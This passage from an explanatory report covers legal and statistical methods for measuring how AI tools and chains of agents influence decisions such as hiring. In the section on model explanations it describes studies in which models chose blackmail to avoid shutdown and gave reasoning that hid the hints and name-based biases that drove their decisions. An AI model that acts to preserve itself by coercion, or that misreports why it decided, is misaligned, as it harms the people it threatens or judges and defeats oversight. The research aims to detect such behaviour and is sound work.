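Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers only solely automated decisions, it matters which step counts as the decision. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, identify five difficulties in applying the article to processes with several stages. All five arise in the hiring example:

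| Difficulty | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| A process can involve enough human input in general but none for some people | A recruiter considers 1,000 applicants, and nobody considers the other 3,000 |
| It is unclear where the decision takes place | The filter's rejection and the recruiter's choice could each count as the decision |
| A "significant" effect could mean a possible effect or one that actually occurs | The filter could have cost any of the 3,000 an interview, but cost about 240 of them one |
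| An early automated step can rule out an outcome whatever a person does later | The recruiter can't invite someone whose application never arrives |
| Attention to the last step can distract from earlier ones | An audit of the recruiter's overrides leaves out the filter |

Binns and Veale conclude that courts and regulators will struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. In a review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt suggests that the last difficulty may be the most important, because earlier automated steps shape the choices available to the final decision-maker.

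The later SCHUFA judgment partly resolved where the decision takes place. Its test is whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so a court still has to examine the last step before it can classify an earlier one. Measurement can help with the third difficulty, since the filter trial estimates how many people lost an interview, but it can't settle whether the law should protect only those people or all 3,000.

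Evidence from British employers shows that the first difficulty occurs in practice. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most of the employers it engaged with regarded their recruitment tools as decision support. But it often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low scorers' results. In one case study, a manager sees every candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating, but only glances at the red candidates before clicking to reject them. The regulator considers those rejections solely automated.

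A rating can therefore act as a filter without hiding any candidates. An employer with such a tool should run its withholding trial separately for each colour. If withholding the rating changes many decisions about red candidates and few about green ones, the overall average will understate the rating's influence on red candidates, who lose most from it.

### Ranking

A ranked list shows every candidate, but those near the top get more attention. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, asked 142 people recruited online to choose one or three candidates from lists of 10 or 20. When candidates varied widely in how well they suited the job, 18% of choices came from the bottom half of the list, compared with 31% when candidates were more alike. These figures don't isolate the influence of position, because the better candidates tended to be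 nearer the top.

The experiment also showed the same candidates in different orders, which is a better test. When the list favoured European candidates, non-Europeans were on average 22% less likely than Europeans to make the shortlist. When it favoured non-European candidates, the gap was only 1%. Placing non-Europeans higher therefore removed their disadvantage but did not give them an advantage. Telling participants that an AI had selected the candidates had no significant effect on how much they favoured candidates at the top of the list. The participants were not professional recruiters, who may read further down the list.

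The best-known experiments on ranking concern web searches about elections. Epstein and Robertson found in five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters that biased search rankings could shift preferences by 20% or more, according to an abstract reproduced by The Living Library. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift of 39.0% in a replication.

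These percentages are easy to misread. Epstein et al. (2024) calculate such shifts by dividing the increase in the number of people who favour a candidate by the number who favoured that candidate at the start. If 40 of 100 people favour a candidate before seeing the results and 56 do afterwards, the shift is 40%, although only a net 16 of the 100 changed their minds. In their experiment, the shift rose from 42.4% after one biased platform to 66.7% after three, so a trial with a single exposure may understate the influence of repeated exposure.

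Epstein took part in all of this search research, so the replications are not independent. The participants were also easier to influence than most people would be. The elections research used undecided voters. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) covered other topics and excluded people with strong opinions. The results are most relevant to recruiters choosing between candidates they consider about equal.

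### Summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms, and others had none. The table gives the shift towards the summary's position in standard deviations, compared with no summary:

| | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
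|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25* | 0.27* |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 | 0.21* |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 | 0.23* |

*Statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The shifts in attitude were about a third as large as the average anchoring effect of 0.8. Intentions and policy views, which are closer to decisions, shifted less. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries changed attitudes somewhat more when placed at the top of the page than in the middle.

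UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment with 70 people. Participants said they would buy a product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review, and in 52% after reading the original. The difference is 32 percentage points, or a rate about 1.6 times as high, which the university misstates as "32% more likely".

The researchers chose summaries that had drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. Such changes are rare. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found that four models turned a negative Amazon review into a positive summary in 1.4% to 2.2% of cases. If only those summaries influenced buyers, and each did so by 32 points, the average influence across all summaries would be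 under 1 point. The models were also old or small, and current ones may distort reviews less often.

A summary has less influence on people who also read the original. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products three times, first after reading the description, then after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and finally after reading the other. The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. An employer that wants to limit a summary's influence could therefore show recruiters the application before the summary.

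Doctors usually have their own source of information too, because they can question the patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of PreA, a chatbot used before consultations with specialists. The trial found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between doctors' notes with and without the chatbot, and a classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy wholesale from the chatbot, but these comparisons could have missed changes that differed from patient to patient.

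### Drafts that a person signs

Most research on AI drafts concerns doctors' replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and almost always edited them when they did. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply as those without, and wrote significantly longer messages. In the examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance.

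Researchers often measure such changes by edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn the draft into the final text. This has the same weakness as an agreement rate. A doctor who leaves a sentence unchanged might have written the same thing without the draft, and adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the advice. A deleted passage can also influence the doctor. One draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy for a patient's elbow. A doctor who had not thought of an X-ray might order one after reading this, even if they deleted the whole draft.

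A better method is to list the decisions a message can contain, such as ordering a test or offering an appointment. Researchers can then compare the decisions in messages from doctors randomly assigned to receive AI drafts with those from doctors who write without them. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* has a suitable design for discharge summaries and referrals. Eight doctors edited AI drafts, nine wrote without AI, and the researchers also assessed unedited drafts. But the trial was small and aimed to assess time and quality.

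Writing with AI can also change what the writer thinks. Xu and colleagues cite research in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted users' attitudes towards the AI's position. If an employer's AI tool drafts a rejection letter before the recruiter has recorded a decision, the draft works as a recommendation to reject. Once the decision is recorded, the tool can influence little but the wording.

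### A summary that omits one fact

The EU's draft guidelines and Colorado's statute both treat tools that organise information more leniently than tools that evaluate people. A summary with no score or recommendation seems to belong in the first group, but it could still influence the decision, for example by leaving out the three years that an applicant spent managing a team.

The employer can test the effect with two summaries of the same invented application, one with the fact and one without. Suppose 60% of recruiters invite the applicant when the summary mentions the job and 35% when it doesn't. If the tool makes an omission this serious in 4% of summaries, it affects 40 of the 1,000 applicants and costs about 10 of them an interview. (These numbers are invented.)

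The average effect is only 1 percentage point, so if recruiters invite about 30% of applicants, a trial comparing decisions with and without summaries would need about 33,000 applications in each group to detect it. The test with invented applications needs about 60 recruiters for each version. It can show that an omission affects decisions, and the employer can then check a sample of real summaries to see how often such omissions occur.

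Every summary leaves something out, so an omission alone doesn't turn organising into evaluating. A more useful test seems to be whether the omissions favour some people over others. Leaving everyone's hobbies out of summaries of job applications mostly saves time. Quan, in *Soft deception by design*, found that AI summaries of reviews raised the sentiment score of bad hotels by up to 0.4 and that of good hotels by 0.2, which made the hotels look more alike. A tool that did the same to job applications would help weak applicants and disadvantage strong ones without giving a verdict on anyone.

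### A neutral order under time pressure

Sorting applications by surname can affect who is invited, even though it involves no evaluation. Suppose the recruiter has one day for 1,000 applications, reads the first 400 carefully and skims the rest, then invites 25% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the two groups are equally good, having a surname late in the alphabet lowers an applicant's chance of being invited by 15 percentage points.

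The employer can check whether the groups are equally good by putting the applications in random order and comparing the invitation rates by position. Random order also spreads the disadvantage evenly, although the people who come last still suffer from it. If the recruiter had a week to read the applications, they might treat everyone alike. The influence comes from the order and the deadline together, so a regulator who looks only at the software's purpose will miss it.

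The UK Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications. According to *When is a decision automated?*, it defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. The Home Office could have tested its defence by sending a random sample of applications to a different group from the one the tool chose. If similar applications had then been refused at different rates, the allocation would have influenced the decisions, even though officials made all of them.

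## Tracing influence through a chain of AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or operating other software. When several agents form a chain, each works from the previous agent's output, so a preparatory step can influence the final decision without anyone seeing it.

Suppose four agents now do the work of the employer's filter. The first searches for information about an applicant, the second summarises everything in the file, the third scores the applicant and the fourth recommends whether to reject. The employer follows the recommendation automatically. The chain has rejected one application, and the employer wants to know how much the summary influenced the result.

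Because the chain is software, engineers can do a replay, in which they return the chain to an earlier state, change one step, and run it again.

### How a replay works

A replay takes five steps:

1. Log every agent's full input and output, every tool result and every message between agents, along with the version and settings of each model.
2. Restore the chain to its state just before the step in question. The earlier steps do not run again, because the engineers supply their recorded results.
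3. Delete the step's output, replace it with something else, or resample it, meaning that the same agent does the step again.
4. Let the rest of the chain run as usual and record the final decision.
5. Repeat this many times, do the same with the step unaltered, and compare the decisions.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a logging system that automates most of this. SymTrace restarts the original agents and intercepts each request they make to a model or a tool. If the request matches the log, SymTrace returns the recorded result, and if it doesn't, the replay stops. From the chosen step onwards, the agents use live models and tools again.

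Holding the earlier steps fixed matters because a complete rerun can change them too. If the employer reran the whole chain with a different kind of summary and the applicant passed, the cause might be something new in the search results rather than the summary. Luan and colleagues tried to reproduce 536 failures by agents on web tasks. Complete reruns produced the same failure 68% of the time, and replays with the earlier steps fixed did so 81% of the time.

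### Unchanged replays

Neither figure is 100%, even though Luan and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero, which should make it choose the most likely next word every time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that the output of models on shared servers still varies because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. Some recent models don't let users set the temperature.

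The recorded decision is therefore a poor baseline. Suppose the engineers replay the chain 50 times with the original summary, and it rejects the applicant 35 times, or 70%. They then replace the summary with the full file for the later agents, and the chain rejects the applicant 23 times out of 50, or 46%. (All numbers in this example are invented.) The summary's influence, compared with the full file, is 24 percentage points. Comparing the 46% with the single recorded rejection, counted as 100%, would instead give 54 points.

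*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this correction in its scoring rule. A model reads the record of another agent's failed run and may change one action. Its score is the success rate after the change, minus the success rate after replaying the original action from the same point. The best of 13 models scored 51 points. Canale and Soulis also dropped runs whose outcome was unstable when they replayed them unchanged, which left 103 of 143.

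Engineers can also use unchanged replays to check whether they restored the state correctly, provided they compare the replays with the original run and not just with each other. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a simulated environment, in which tools failed at random, at 24 points and let a fixed program continue from each. Five copies restored from the same save always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The save had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the failures. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. The final results had matched all along, so checking only the results would have missed the fault.

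### How many replays are enough

With 50 replays of each kind, the standard error of the 24-point difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 50) ≈ 0.096, or 9.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 43 points. The summary probably matters, but the employer can't tell whether it matters a little or a great deal. To narrow the interval to 5 points on either side, the number of replays of each kind would have to be

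1.96² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 0.05² ≈ 700.

Running 700 replays is practical for a short chain, but less so for an agent that works for hours. The replays would also cover only one application. The engineers should spread their replays over a random sample of applications to learn how much summaries influence the chain on average.

### Deleting, replacing and resampling

The measured influence depends on what the engineers do to the step, because each alteration is a different comparison condition:

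| What the later agents receive | Rejections | Change from 70% | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (summary deleted) | 88% | +18 points | The effect of having this summary instead of a gap |
| The full file (summary replaced) | 46% | −24 points | The effect of summarising instead of passing everything on |
| A new summary by the same agent (resampled) | 66% | −4 points | The effect of this particular summary compared with the agent's usual ones |

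An employer that only deleted the summary would conclude that the summary helped the applicant, because the scoring agent gives low scores when it has little information. An employer that only replaced the summary would conclude that it harmed the applicant. Each would be right about the comparison it made. Resampling shows a small effect because the summarizing agent's summaries are similar. If that agent leaves out the same job every time, resampling can't reveal the harm.

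The same issue arises in research on how training examples influence a model. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that ranking examples by the effect of removing them gives a different order from ranking them by the effect of changing their weight, even when both effects are computed exactly.

The closest real counterpart to the hiring chain is a study of agents that summarise their own history when it grows too long. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, stopped agents at the same decision points and sampled 24 possible next actions under several versions of the history. They then measured how far the choices departed from those made with the full history, where 0 means no difference:

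| What happened to the most recent stretch of history | Departure from full-history choices |
|---|---|
| Kept word for word, after a summary of earlier events | 0.149 |
| Summarised | 0.233 |
| Left out | 0.289 |

In these terms, summarising the events was closer to leaving them out than to keeping them. Min and colleagues let the agents continue from 590 such points. At the first step, agents with a new summary made about 11 more failed or blocked actions per 100 than agents with the unsummarised events. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the study rebuilt each state by repeating the recorded actions and did not measure whether the rebuilt states matched the originals.

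Replacing a step can also change more than engineers intend. The full file is much longer than the summary, and the scoring agent may respond to the length. To test this, the engineers could add irrelevant text to the summary and see whether rejections change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list replacements of equal length but neutral content as a possible control. A replacement summary should also carry the same label as the original, because models respond to the apparent source of a text. In experiments by Chen and colleagues that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, models were 23 to 93 points more likely to openly correct a false claim when the same words appeared under a different role, such as in a user's message instead of the model's own earlier thought.

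Deleting a step sometimes improves the result. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 10,000 agent runs in which agents did worse with a poorly specified plan than with no plan.

### Early steps that fix later choices

Early steps can have large effects that a reader of the log would overlook. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted the documents the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run after each deletion. They also measured how useful each document looked on its own by giving it to a model with the question.

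Across 23,322 observations, the two measures were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.03). About 36% of the documents looked useless but helped the agent. In one case, the agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage that identified the governor as Linda Lingle didn't mention her party, but the agent needed her name to look it up. Some of the smaller effects may be random variation, because even with randomness switched off, a model doesn't always give the same output for the same input.

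Two experiments summarised by Pakhomov and Nijkamp show that an agent's past can strongly affect what it does next. In ChainSWE, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work. In the other experiment, models played repeated games in which they could cooperate or not. Replacing 78 rounds in the record of 80 past rounds with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%, though the effect was smaller for weaker models.

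Other studies show that early choices persist but don't test whether they cause later ones. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), coding agents wrote a main file and then four others that did not depend on it. The model Qwen 3.6 Plus chose products from its own provider's ecosystem in 4.5% of main files, but when it did, the ecosystem reappeared in the later files at a rate of 77.8%. The first choice may have caused the later ones, or the products may have suited those projects throughout. Replacing the main file and having the agent write the later files again would distinguish these explanations.

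*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports 30 runs in which an agent delegated 50 tasks in a row, choosing between two other agents each time. It typically settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it had picked the worse one. Replaying a run from round 20 would show that almost nothing could change the agent's choice, but replaying it from round 1 might show that a single early result decided it. Similarly, replaying the hiring chain from the scoring step holds the search fixed, so it can't measure the search's influence.

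Repeated runs can agree closely even when all of them are wrong, as Mehta and Datta (2026) note in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*. If the chain rejected an applicant in 50 out of 50 unchanged replays, this would show that the rejection was not bad luck, but the summary behind all 50 rejections could still be wrong.

### Which agent caused a failure, and when

Most research on tracing results back through agents concerns failures. Zhang, Yin and colleagues defined the task in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They call a mistake "decisive" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if there are several such mistakes, they count the earliest. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each failure with the responsible agent and step.

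The best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Scores have risen since. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had a model turn each log into a graph of which step used which earlier output, and then search the graph:

| Part of the benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
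| Systems that an algorithm had assembled | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| A system that people had designed | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the improvement comes from better models, since the same model found the right step in 46.4% of cases in the first group just by reading the raw log. Naming the right agent is also weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the older model GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of cases in the second group but the right step in only 7%.

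These methods predict what a correction would have done without carrying it out. The benchmark's labels are also judgments, and each expert was unsure about 15–30% of them. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. On three sets of failures by customer-service agents, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had abandoned the task, and the labels marked the point where they stopped.

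Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for a step after which success was no longer possible. They found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11%), and the last-step rule did little better than chance on those failures. Across other agents and tasks, the share of failures with such a step ranged from 0% to 87%. There may therefore be no good answer to which step caused a failure. For example, if the hiring chain rejects someone because no agent looked for a portfolio, there is no wrong action to correct.

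One way to get more reliable labels is to insert an error into a successful run and check that the run then fails. *AgenTracer* (2025) used this method, along with corrections to failed runs, to label more than 2,000 examples. But inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that two trained classifiers were about 46 points more accurate on inserted errors.

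The step where a correction works may not be the step where the error began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, where the run first went wrong, from the decisive step, where a correction would have prevented the failure. Suppose the search agent adds a bankruptcy to the applicant's file that belongs to someone with the same name, and the summarising agent doesn't notice. Correcting the summary would prevent the rejection, but the error began with the search.

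Failure attribution is also narrower than measuring influence, because it needs a correct outcome and a mistake. An accurate summary of a weak application is not a failure, but it can be the main reason for a rejection, and a law about material influence could still apply to it.

### Influence through a particular agent

If the scoring agent and the recommending agent both read the summary, it may affect the decision through both. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023), by Triantafyllou and colleagues, defines the part of an action's effect that passes through a chosen set of agents. This extends the concept of an indirect effect to a chain with many participants.

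In the example, the engineers could give the full file only to the scoring agent, and give the recommending agent the original summary and the new score. If rejections fall from 70% to 52%, this change accounts for 18 of the 24 percentage points. The other 6 appear only when the recommending agent also reads the full file. An employer that wanted to reduce the summary's influence would start with the scoring agent.

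A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), splits the total effect of an action into two parts. One part passes through later agents' responses, and the method divides it among those agents. The other passes through changes in the agents' environment, such as an altered database. The distinction matters when an early agent has edited the applicant's record, because later agents may act on that record even if they never see the early agent's message.

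These methods estimate what would have happened in the same run, with the same random outcomes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so each replay can turn out differently. The method in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) stores the random numbers behind the model's choices, changes the user's request and reuses the same numbers. It still has to estimate the randomness in the outside world. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't control the model's random numbers, so it has to average over many replays.

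### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can treat each sentence as a step. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. From the first set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning. They then compared the final answers in the two sets.

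Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than sentences that did calculations. But calculations appeared to matter most on a second measure, in which Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. This is probably because an interrupted model needs the result of the calculation, whereas a model that can continue would do the calculation anyway once it has chosen the plan. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so analysing a solution of that length with 100 continuations per sentence takes about 14,400 runs.

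In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues found that models often restore a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. They therefore resampled until the idea stayed away before measuring its effect. They also found that sentences the model itself had produced at that point changed its decisions more than sentences with the same meaning that were written by hand or taken from another model, which had small and unstable effects.

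### Why a model's own explanation is not a measurement

An agent's reasoning, or its answer when asked what influenced it, can be wrong about what produced its decision, because any explanation it gives is another output of the model. The lawyers who threw loaded dice were similarly wrong about how the dice had influenced them. Reading the reasoning or asking the agent may still seem the easiest way to find out.

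A model may give reasons that had little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues tested four models in a fictional scenario where an AI system learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some runs the models chose blackmail, and their reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing such statements barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, and sentences that worked out a plan had a larger effect.

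A model may also leave out something that did have an effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They picked 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, and copied growing portions of its reasoning into a prompt that had no hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The hint had slightly biased many small choices, such as whether to stop and reconsider, so no single sentence was responsible.

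In a hiring experiment from the same paper, a model decided whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on each résumé. Models virtually never mention race or gender in such reasoning, but the name changed how often this model made ordinary-sounding remarks, such as that the applicant was overqualified. On average across eight résumés, differences in these remarks statistically accounted for 77.5% of the gap between its decisions on Black women and on White men. An employer that read the explanations would have found plausible reasons and no sign of bias. To detect the bias, the employer would have had to change the name and run the model again. The model was small and is now old, but the method works on any model.

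An explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. If the scoring agent writes that a gap in employment lowered the score, the engineers can fill the gap in the file and replay the run. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies a similar test to the reasoning itself, replacing a step with one that contradicts it and running the agent from there. If the answer stays the same, the original step may have been irrelevant. But the agent may have ignored the replacement because it fitted badly with the surrounding text, as Macar and colleagues' results suggest. A changed answer is therefore stronger evidence that the step mattered than an unchanged answer is that it didn't.

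### Where replay stops working

Engineers can't restore systems they don't control to an earlier state. If the search agent emailed a former employer for a reference, a replay can't unsend the message. Shah's method excludes tools with such side effects. Canale and Soulis avoided the problem by using a simulated office, which they could restore even after an agent had sent an email or issued a refund. Recorded tool results help only while the agents make the same requests. Once the altered step leads an agent to search for something new, the log won't contain the result, and a live search may return pages that did not exist at the time of the original decision. The employer can keep a frozen copy of its own databases, but not of the web. It also can't replay a decision if the vendor withdraws the model that made it.

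Agents that compensate for a missing step can also change the measured effect. Suppose the scoring agent finds no summary and opens the full file instead. Deleting the summary then has the same effect as replacing it with the file, and the 18-point rise in rejections becomes a 24-point fall. If the employer plans to remove the summarising agent, it should let the other agents compensate in the replay, as they would in practice. If it wants to know how the scoring agent responds with no information, it should block access to the file.

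Influence is hardest to trace when a person makes the final decision. Suppose the employer stops rejecting applicants automatically and has a recruiter approve each recommendation. The replays still show that the full file reduces recommendations to reject from 70% to 46%, but they don't show what the recruiter would do. Having a language model play the recruiter wouldn't solve this, because it may respond to recommendations differently than a person would.

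The employer can combine the replays with an experiment on people. Suppose that an audit with test files like this one, which shows the recommendations at random, finds that recruiters invite 15% of applicants whom the chain recommends rejecting and 65% of those whom it recommends interviewing. The 24-point change in recommendations would then raise the applicant's chance of an interview by

0.24 × (65 − 15) = 12 percentage points.

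This calculation assumes that the recruiter sees only the recommendation from the chain. If the recruiter also sees the summary, it can influence them directly, so the audit has to vary the summary as well. The 12-point figure is also based on how recruiters respond on average, and the recruiter who handled this application may defer to the chain more than most or hardly at all.

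## Whether the AI changed one particular decision

An auditor wants to know how many of the 1,000 decisions would change if the recruiter stopped seeing the tool's recommendations, while a rejected applicant wants to know whether they would have got an interview without the tool's advice. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, draws the same distinction between the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer and the claim that David's 30 years of smoking caused David's cancer. A withholding trial answers the auditor's question on average, but it usually gives only a range for the probability that the advice changed the applicant's result.

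### The range that the trial allows

In the hiring example, the recruiter agrees with the tool in 900 of 1,000 cases when the recommendation is visible and 840 when it is hidden. Let a be the number of decisions that move to the tool's advice because the recruiter sees it, and b the number that move away from it. Then

a − b = 900 − 840 = 60.

The recruiter disagrees with the tool 160 times without the recommendation and 100 times with it, so a can't be more than 160 and b can't be more than 100. The total number of changed decisions, a + b, is therefore between 60 (if b is 0) and 260 (if b is 100), or between 6% and 26% of all decisions.

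For someone whose result matched the tool's advice, the relevant figure is the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define it as the probability that an outcome would not have happened without the supposed cause, given that both did happen. Of the 900 matching decisions, *a* would have gone the other way, where *a* is between 60 and 160, so the probability is between 60/900 = 6.7% and 160/900 = 17.8%. Tian and Pearl prove that narrowing these bounds requires more data or further assumptions.

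Civil courts often ask whether something was more probably than not the cause. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as enough, meaning that the outcome is more than twice as common with the cause as without it. If nothing else distorts the comparison, a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 50%. Here the relative risk is only 90/84 = 1.07, and the upper bound of 17.8% shows that the probability is below 50%. The low relative risk alone doesn't show this, because it fixes only the lower bound.

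### Whether advice ever pushes people away

The range shrinks to a single number if the output never pushes anyone away from the recommended decision, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. Then b is 0, exactly 6% of decisions changed, and the probability of necessity is 6.7%.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption, because some recruiters react against a tool they distrust. A recruiter might also decide the same close case differently on Monday and on Friday, so chance alone will produce some changes in both directions. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) also warns that monotonicity may not hold in practice.

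An employer can refute the assumption but not confirm it. If showing the recommendation lowers agreement with it in some group of applications, some decisions in that group moved away from the recommendation. This may have happened in the Utah bail trial. Where the assessment did not recommend release, judges released 16% of defendants when they saw the assessment and 15% when they didn't, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

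Tian and Pearl offer another check, which combines the trial with ordinary records. Suppose recruiters outside the trial can choose whether to open the recommendation. If opening it never causes a recruiter to disagree with it, the overall agreement rate must fall between 84%, the rate if no one opened it, and 90%, the rate if everyone did. A rate of 80% or 93% would mean either that this assumption is false or that the applications differ from those in the trial.

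A weaker assumption is easier to defend but lowers the upper limits less. Suppose only that the recruiter is at least as likely to agree with a visible recommendation in cases where they would have agreed anyway as in cases where they would have disagreed. Then at most 16% × 90% = 14.4% of decisions switch to match the tool's advice. The upper limit on the share of decisions changed falls from 26% to 22.8%, and the upper limit on the probability of necessity falls from 17.8% to 16%.

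### Rejections, and applicants of the same kind

The range of 6.7% to 17.8% mixes invitations with rejections, so it doesn't yet apply to a rejected applicant. The employer has to calculate the bounds for rejections separately. Suppose that the tool advised against 700 applicants and recommended the other 300. (This split is invented, but it adds up to the usual 900 and 840.)

| | Tool advised against (700) | Tool recommended (300) |
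|---|---|---|
| Matching decisions if the recruiter sees the advice | 630 rejections | 270 invitations |
| Matching decisions if the advice is hidden | 570 rejections | 270 invitations |
| Probability that showing the advice was necessary for a match | 9.5% to 20.6% | 0% to 11.1% |

All 60 additional matches are rejections, so for an applicant rejected in line with the tool's advice, the probability that the tool changed the decision is higher than the pooled figures. The recruiter also rejects 30 people whom the tool recommended. For them, this probability could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The recruiter might have rejected all 30 anyway, or might have interviewed all 30 if the tool's recommendations had not been irritating.

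*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that knowing more about the applicant can narrow the bounds. Suppose that 520 of the 700 applicants lack an important qualification, and the recruiter rejects them with or without the advice. The other 180 are close cases, of whom the recruiter rejects 110 after seeing the advice and 50 without it. For the 520, the probability of necessity is zero. For a rejected close case, it is at least 60/110, or about 55%, and could be 100%, so the advice more likely than not made the difference.

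The probability that the AI changed the decision in a close case is therefore 9.5% to 20.6% if the applicant is treated as one of the 630 rejected applicants, and 55% to 100% if treated as one of the 110. Each range is correct for its group. The narrower group is more informative, but it contains only about 90 applicants in each half of the trial, so the 55% is a rough estimate. The employer also has to define the groups by facts that existed before the recruiter saw the advice. A recruiter's later remark that an application was "borderline" can't be used, because the advice may have prompted it.

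Access logs can also help when combined with a trial. Suppose recruiters open the recommendation in 400 of 1,000 ordinary cases and agree with it in 340 of them (85%), and agree in 540 of the 600 cases where they don't open it (90%). According to the trial, they would disagree with the tool in 160 of the 1,000 cases if they never saw its advice. The unopened cases account for 60 of those disagreements, so the other 100 must be among the opened cases, where recruiters disagreed only 60 times. Reading the advice therefore changed between 40 and 100 decisions from disagreement to agreement. Dividing by the 340 matches in opened cases gives a probability of necessity between 12% and 29% for a match where the recruiter read the recommendation. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to narrow such ranges further when someone knows part of how the causes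 are connected.

### When either of two tools would have been enough

Suppose the employer also uses a tool that marks a written test, and the recruiter rejects anyone either tool advises against. Both tools advise against one applicant. Philosophers call this rejection overdetermined because removing only one tool would not have prevented it, but removing both would have given the applicant an interview.

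If the employer hid only one tool at a time, a trial would show no influence in cases like this. To detect the influence, the employer has to hide both tools in some of the cases.

A similar difficulty arises in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in that field. The test counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, neither tool caused the rejection, which seems wrong because nothing else caused it.

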